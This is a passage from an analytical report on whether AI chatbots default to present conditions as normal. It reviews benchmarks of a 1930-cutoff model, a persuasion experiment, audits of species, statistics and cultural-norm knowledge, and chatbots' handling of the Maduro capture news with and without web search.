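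The researchers scored models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the model assigns probabilities to the real answer and several false ones, and gets a point if the real answer is the most probable. In free writing, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with the real one. On harder questions, the Claude model also compares the model's answer with false answers of varying quality.

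| Model | Scoring | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Likelihood | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Talkie, post-trained | Free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Free writing | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Free writing | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
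| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie had the best likelihood scores but did much worse than the commercial models in free writing. Scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable because the tasks are different, and the researchers couldn't meaningfully apply likelihood scoring to the commercial models.

The rankings differ because the methods test different abilities. Likelihood scoring measures how much probability a model assigns to the wording of the period. A modern model may have all the facts and still assign a higher probability to a false answer in modern prose than to a real one from 1888. On the longer answers, this can push modern models' scores below chance. Free writing favours large models that are good at reasoning and following instructions, because a model can reason at length about how an author of 1888 would have put something and needs to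 find only one acceptable answer. Talkie has only 13 billion parameters and struggled to follow even the instructions for filling gaps.

High scores in free writing show that a model can describe a period accurately when told the date, but not that it treats the period's conditions as normal, just as a historian can describe a Victorian kitchen accurately without finding it ordinary. Likelihood is closer to a measure of a model's default picture of normal conditions, so Talkie's lead on likelihood is the more interesting result here. But every question in *Chronologic* describes a source and its period, so neither method tests a model's defaults when a question gives no date.

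Free writing also has more room for improvement than the scores for facts suggest. The researchers set the scale for harder questions so that real answers from the period average 90, and the best models reach about 72 on written passages. The judge agreed with people 69 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. All the reasoning models tested could also recognise most of their own failures, picking the real answer over their own poor one 71 to 84 per cent of the time when shown both.

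### Size, style and surviving text

Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie on recent web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Comparing the two models separates the effect of the corpus from that of size. Talkie beat the twin in every category under likelihood scoring, so size can't explain its lead. The gap was small on the Brier score, a broader measure that takes all the probabilities into account. Talkie scored 0.157 and the twin 0.163, where lower is better.

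Style explains much of Talkie's lead in filling gaps. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B a little further on 119 books from 1875 to 1924. Its likelihood score for filling gaps rose from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent, close to Talkie's. Its score for facts and reasoning fell slightly, from 37.0 to 34.4, compared with Talkie's 44.0. A small amount of old prose can therefore teach a model to expect period wording without improving its knowledge of the period.

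Talkie's advantage on facts could partly come from having seen the test material. Most of the source texts in *Chronologic* came from Harvard's Institutional Books collection, and Levine and colleagues say they built on the work of the organisation that released it. *Chronologic* found no memorised passages in the four modern models it checked, but it didn't check Talkie.

Scanning errors weaken models trained on old text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional scans of old text gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. On standard tests, Talkie scored below its twin, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject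 matter account for the rest. A weak model's mistakes can also be mistaken for an old-fashioned outlook, as the two-wheeled coach suggests.

Better scanning wouldn't recover what people never wrote down or didn't keep. Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie for their profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, and included physicians, journalists and gentlemen. TypewriterLM's text comes mostly from American and British libraries. Göttlich and colleagues relay a wider warning that such models reflect which archives survived, which of them libraries digitised and which languages dominate. A model trained on this material might get the century right but still describe a physician's household as the ordinary one.

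### People who talk to a model from 1930

Yakura and colleagues tested whether using Talkie, a model trained only on old text, changes people's picture of the past. People tend to think their contemporaries are less moral than earlier generations were, although surveys over the decades show little change. The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to Talkie (121) or GPT-5.5 (119).

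Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned which kind of model they would use, talked to it, and predicted how it would complete four moral sentences, with feedback after each attempt. After another conversation, they repeated the ratings. Half of them finished within 22 minutes.

| Average rating | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
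|---|---|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Today minus 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

The perceived decline disappeared among those who talked to Talkie and hardly changed in the other group. The two groups' changes differed by 0.79 points (95 per cent interval 0.44 to 1.15). Ratings of people today stayed about the same, so participants had revised their view of the past. Talkie also had a smaller effect, of 0.30 points, on comparisons with 20 years ago, a period it had no information about. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their rating for 1930 adjusted their ratings of the years in between to match.

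The Talkie group agreed more strongly than the GPT-5.5 group that talking to the model had changed their view of the past and the present, but they were not significantly more likely to say they had reconsidered their own values. Many had asked the model about women's rights, race and homosexuality. Yakura and colleagues accept that its answers on those subjects may have lowered its overall ratings for kindness and honesty.

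It is also unclear whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. The surveys cited as evidence of little change don't go back to the 1920s, and Talkie reflects what people published rather than how kindly they behaved. The two models differed in size, style and ability as well as in period, and participants knew when they were talking to a historical one. Yakura and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the whole experience rather than the cutoff alone, and recommend comparing Talkie with its modern twin in future studies. They measured beliefs only minutes after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

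Even with these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a short conversation with a model can shift a person's baseline. It didn't test whether a chatbot that presents recent conditions as normal would have a similar effect.

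## What chatbots say about the state of nature, society and institutions

A few minutes with Talkie changed people's picture of life a century ago. Ordinary chatbots have far more users, and researchers have audited their answers on threatened species, world statistics, social norms and the news. In most of these audits, researchers ask for one specific fact and mark the reply right or wrong, which tests whether a model can supply that fact when prompted. The present-as-default fault concerns what a model includes unprompted, so an audit can detect it only if researchers ask open-ended questions and score whether the answers mention the earlier state.

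### Threatened species

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by extinction risk. Its main categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable and Endangered to Critically Endangered. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 21,955 species with Red List assessments from 2022 or 2023. The models had to reply with only a category code, so the test measured only what they knew when asked.

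On average the models gave the right category for 27.2 per cent of species, but scored 94.9 per cent when classifying the same species from kingdom down to family. The taxonomy questions were easier in form because they were multiple-choice and gave partial credit. Still, 27.2 per cent is lower than the 32.2 per cent a program would score by giving every species the most common category, although the paper describes the models as beating that figure. GPT-4.1 did best, with 42.8 per cent.

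A model with an out-of-date picture of nature would tend to give a declining species the milder status it used to have. One frequent error fits this pattern, since the models called Endangered species Vulnerable 2,862 times. But they also confused Near Threatened with Least Concern 3,866 times, 1,009 in one direction and 2,857 in the other. If the paper lists these two numbers in the same order as the categories, most of these errors gave species too severe a status. The errors therefore don't clearly favor milder statuses.

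Uryu didn't compare the wrong answers with each species' earlier status, so the study can't show whether those answers were outdated. The Red List keeps its past assessments, which would make the comparison possible. But Uryu hasn't released the models' answers because the logs contain proprietary Red List data, so another researcher would have to rerun the test.

Many of the failures may have been "null" replies rather than wrong categories. The models were told to reply "null" if they couldn't determine a species' status. The paper gives the 2,862 errors as 21.2 per cent of all misclassifications, which implies a total of about 13,500, but an accuracy of 27.2 per cent over 109,755 answers leaves almost 80,000 that were not correct.

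Uryu attributes the poor scores mainly to weak reasoning, arguing that the models can't apply the numerical thresholds that separate the categories. Missing knowledge seems a simpler explanation. The prompt gave only a species' name and no population figures to compare with a threshold, so a model had to recall the published status. Accuracy was also higher for groups that people write about more, at 50.8 per cent for mammals, 33.5 for amphibians and 19.3 for plants. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may recall the status of many more species.

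Even a model with a perfect score might not know how far species have declined over centuries. The Red List measures past population decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, so a species that lost most of its range centuries ago and has been stable since can be listed as Least Concern. The brown bear, an example in Uryu's instructions, has that status even though it has disappeared from North Africa and most of western Europe.

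### World statistics

The Swedish foundation Gapminder tests what people know about global development. It once asked people in 14 rich countries 12 questions with three options each. Random guessing would get four right on average, but respondents averaged only 2.2, and just 10 per cent did better than chance.

Gapminder has since given chatbots a larger test. Its *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes 365 three-option questions, each in 108 wordings. One asks what share of the world's waste North America generates. The right answer is about 14 per cent, and the other options are 28 and 42. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose 42 per cent when the prompt asked for text for a museum poster, and 14 per cent when it asked for an explanation in three steps. A model's answer to the same question can therefore change with the purpose of the text it is asked to write.

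Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself) grade the replies, and the score leaves out any that they judge indecisive:

correct rate = correct answers ÷ (all answers − indecisive answers).

The rate excludes indecisive answers, so 60 correct, 20 wrong and 20 indecisive answers give 75 per cent. A reply that described how a figure had changed over time but didn't choose an option could count as indecisive.

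At the start of 2025, chatbots far outperformed people but still had some misconceptions, according to *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB. *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, moyartumanley's analysis of the published data, found that every model answered at least about half the questions correctly, compared with a chance level of 33 per cent. OpenAI's o3 did best, and newer models did not always beat older ones.

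The comparison with people makes the models look better than they are. The code for Gapminder's chart, on Observable (2024), describes the questions as ones that humans generally get wrong. A person and a model with equal overall knowledge would score differently on questions chosen because they mislead people.

Gapminder averages each model's results across all questions. It does not separately report results for questions about the direction of change, which would be the most relevant to baselines. Other questions, such as the one about waste, concern current levels. Gapminder publishes each model's score on every question, so anyone could separate the two kinds. Doing so would be especially useful for studying long-term improvements, which research on shifting baseline syndrome has mostly ignored, but it would test only whether a model can pick the right trend from three options.

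Another benchmark shows which period's statistics a model gives by default. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. The standard questions named no year. For a model's answer a and the official figure b, they measured the error as

|a − b| ÷ max(a, b),

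so an answer of 8 per cent unemployment when the figure is 10 has an error of 0.2. For 13 of the 20 models, the average error was lowest against the figures for 2021.

These models therefore defaulted to recent figures, as most people asking for a country's unemployment rate would want, though the figures were slightly out of date. The choice of year also mattered much less than the models' general inaccuracy. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.50 with the 2021 figures and 0.54 with the 2022 figures, while most models had an error of around 0.4 anyway. The models were told to give only the number, so they could not add that a rate had halved since 1990.

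### Norms across societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) drew on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had judged how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

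For each combination, they compared how widely the estimates and the real ratings varied between societies:

relative variation = standard deviation of the model's estimates ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages.

A value of 1 means that societies differ as much in the model's answers as they do in reality. The correlation in the table measures how well the model identifies which societies are more accepting.

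| Model | Relative variation | Average correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models underestimated the differences by more than half, and often placed them between the wrong societies. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar, which would be a case of reporting bias.

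The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society, which comes closer to testing a default. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and in the other model the United States came second. The ratings were less similar to those given by actual Americans, which ranked between fourth and twenty-fourth in similarity among 90 societies, depending on the model. The default was therefore a simplified and inaccurate American picture.

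This study shows that a model can give different answers for different societies and still fall back on a dominant one when the question names none. It compares places rather than periods, so it doesn't show that models default to the present as they default to the United States. The understated differences between societies also resemble the understated changes in public opinion that Saha and colleagues found between survey years.

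It is unclear how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge. In a smaller test with 16 societies, asking in the local language instead of English removed between 22 and 69 per cent of the shortfall in variation, so some of the missing variation may already have been available to the models. But in a further check, the extra variation matched the real differences more closely in only two of the four models.

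### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later the magazine *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes *Wired* at length. The search service Perplexity also rejected the premise and said Maduro was still president as of late 2025.

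Gemini and Claude gave correct, current answers, though Briefly's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, a digest of the same article, reports that Claude "initially balked". Until it searched, Claude had no more information about the event than ChatGPT. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026) gives ChatGPT 5.1's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024 and says Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to January 2025. Both dates are about a year or more before the capture, so the cutoffs alone can't explain why ChatGPT denied it and Claude didn't.

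Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the difference to when the systems search. When researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism repeated *Wired*'s question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. On the same day, Republic World (2026) asked a slightly different question, whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news reports but treated them as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

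The psychologist Gary Marcus gave *Wired* a different explanation. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, he argues that language models remain tied to the date of their training and are unreliable when something new happens. He also found that OpenAI had apparently fixed this particular answer within a couple of hours. The two explanations are compatible, because a model receives the news only if it decides to search, and its training influences what it says otherwise.

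A chatbot may also search less thoroughly when a question sounds unlikely. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and *Columbia Journalism Review* interpreted this to mean that the system used less computing power on it. If the system does this because a question seems implausible, it will search least carefully when the model's predictions are most likely to be wrong.

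### Ignorance and disbelief

A model can justifiably say it has no record of an event after its cutoff, but ChatGPT asserted that the event hadn't happened. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that chatbots also dismissed screenshots of the news that users offered as proof, calling them fakes or rumours. This resembles the third fault, in which a model rejects a 1962 logbook because its figures look impossible today. But the reports come from online forums, and screenshots are easy to forge.

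Even a denial in the face of evidence doesn't prove that the model found the event incredible. A rational reader would judge a surprising claim by the rule

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

If the chance of such a capture is 1 per cent a year, the chance over the 15 months between ChatGPT's cutoff and the event is about 1.2 per cent, or odds of roughly 1 to 79. If a screenshot is 1,000 times as likely to exist when the story is true as when it is false, the odds become about 13 to 1 in favour. If hoaxes are so common that the screenshot is only ten times as likely to exist when the story is true, the odds are still about 8 to 1 against.

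Two different mistakes would lead a model to reject the stronger screenshot. The first is to assume that today is its cutoff date, which can happen even when the prompt states the date correctly. This leaves no time for the event to happen, so the starting odds are zero and no evidence can raise them. The second is to get the date right but treat the event as unbelievable because it is unprecedented. A model that gave the event a one-in-a-million chance would end with odds of 1 to 1,000.

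There was some precedent for the capture. American troops invaded Panama in December 1989, and in January 1990 they took its leader, Manuel Noriega, to the United States for trial. The news from Caracas should have seemed less implausible to a model that gave that case enough weight.

Other research suggests that models do sometimes disbelieve unusual events. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models don't reliably distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. Their performance fell when an event was atypical or when word associations were misleading, so they may have judged what was possible partly by what was typical. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that labelled a real construction accident as fake because it judged the injury, impalement on a steel bar, highly improbable. In another case from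 the paper, the system correctly rejected a video of an asteroid striking the moon, partly because such an event would have been major news. Suspicion of unusual events is often useful, and these two cases don't show how often it leads to errors.

Researchers have begun to build test data for telling the two mistakes apart. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) pairs 10,280 false statements with true ones. Some of the false statements contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that light travels slower than sound. Others alter a real event from before the model's cutoff, and a third group describes events dated after it. The paper assumes that a model has no prior belief about the third group. The Maduro case casts doubt on that, because a model can have strong expectations about a period it has never read about. It would be more informative to compare how a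 model responds to ordinary and extraordinary true events from after the cutoff. A model that rejected both would probably have the date wrong, while one that rejected only the extraordinary events would be showing disbelief.

### What live search changes

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, in *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, measured the effect of search over two weeks in February 2026. Every day they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions based on that day's reports from six regional BBC News services, and asked six chatbots to answer them. All six chatbots had knowledge cutoffs more than a year before the test. With search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent of the questions correctly and Grok 4 95.0 per cent.

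The researchers then tested four models with search switched off, using only the questions about the United States and Canada. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51 and 61 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 20 per cent, since each question had five options. The models answered more than half the questions correctly even though they could not have read about the events, presumably because the right option was often the most plausible one. Expecting the present to resemble the recent past usually works well from one year to the next, but it would miss a slow trend.

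When search was on, most of the remaining errors came from failing to find the right material. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by two of the researchers, reports that in 38.8 per cent of the 1,497 wrong answers, the model failed to find a relevant page. In another 32.7 per cent, it used a related page with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, but one model found an English-language site that gave 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. A user who asked about an unusual local catch could likewise receive a better-known figure for a different area or year.

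Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in each of 100 questions to make its premise false. They counted an answer as correct if the model rejected the premise or recovered the true facts. These questions had six options, so guessing would have scored 16.7 per cent.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
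| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 missed almost two-thirds of the false premises, whereas a later version of ChatGPT rejected a true one about Maduro. General scepticism can't easily explain both results. Both errors would follow if the models' answers depended largely on how usual a claim sounded, since a wrong name or figure in an otherwise ordinary news story sounds more plausible than the overnight capture of a president. The evidence is only suggestive, because the Maduro case is a single event and ChatGPT apparently hadn't searched.

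Search works well for facts after the cutoff, though these scores are probably higher than users would get in conversation. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer in their own words. The benefit of search for baselines is less clear. A search for the state of a fishery may return a page that describes a century of decline, or one that gives only last year's landings. In *WorldBench*, giving one model access to web documents reduced its average error from 0.416 to 0.231, but the official figures used for scoring were averages of the last three years. The test therefore shows that retrieval brought answers closer to present conditions, but not whether they included earlier ones.

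### No audit scores the long trend

No published study seems to score whether chatbots mention long-term trends when answering open questions about present conditions. Several studies collect free-form answers about nature or institutions but score them on other qualities.

The most relevant study on nature asked four chatbots the same questions about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. Its lead author, van der Ven, warns in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that uncritical users may adopt the chatbots' biases. According to the Daily Climate's summary, *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions, emphasised the responsibility of governments over that of businesses and investors, and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. Treating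 a recent state of nature as normal could lead chatbots to propose incremental solutions, because the loss would look small and seem to need only a small repair. Post-training that favours moderate answers could have the same effect. The transcripts might show how far back the chatbots traced each problem, but the reported findings don't cover this.

Local knowledge matters for baselines because older residents may hold the only evidence of earlier abundance, as in the Bijagós archipelago. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* describes another relevant audit, which examined whose expertise chatbots draw on when they discuss conservation. The audit did not examine which earlier state of nature chatbots use for comparison.

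In the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts in 15 countries rated answers from eight free chatbots for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. An answer could describe a court's present powers, omit that the court had lost half of them over the previous thirty years, and still do well on all four.

Measures of environmental concern also don't show what a model treats as normal, since a model can express great concern about insects and still use their numbers in 1990 as the natural level. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models questions from German surveys of environmental attitudes. Many expressed more concern than the average German respondent, though their answers shifted toward whatever political position the user stated.

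Suitable questions for an open audit already exist. *CLINB* (2025) took its questions from the logs of chatclimate.ai, a chatbot about climate change, with roughly 30 on each of six topics. Scientists classed 29.2 per cent of them as actively debated. The users wanted to know the answers, so few of the questions are likely to ask for a historical comparison that the user didn't need. An audit would still have to separate questions that call for a baseline from those that need only the current figure, like the trader's question about Tuesday's market.
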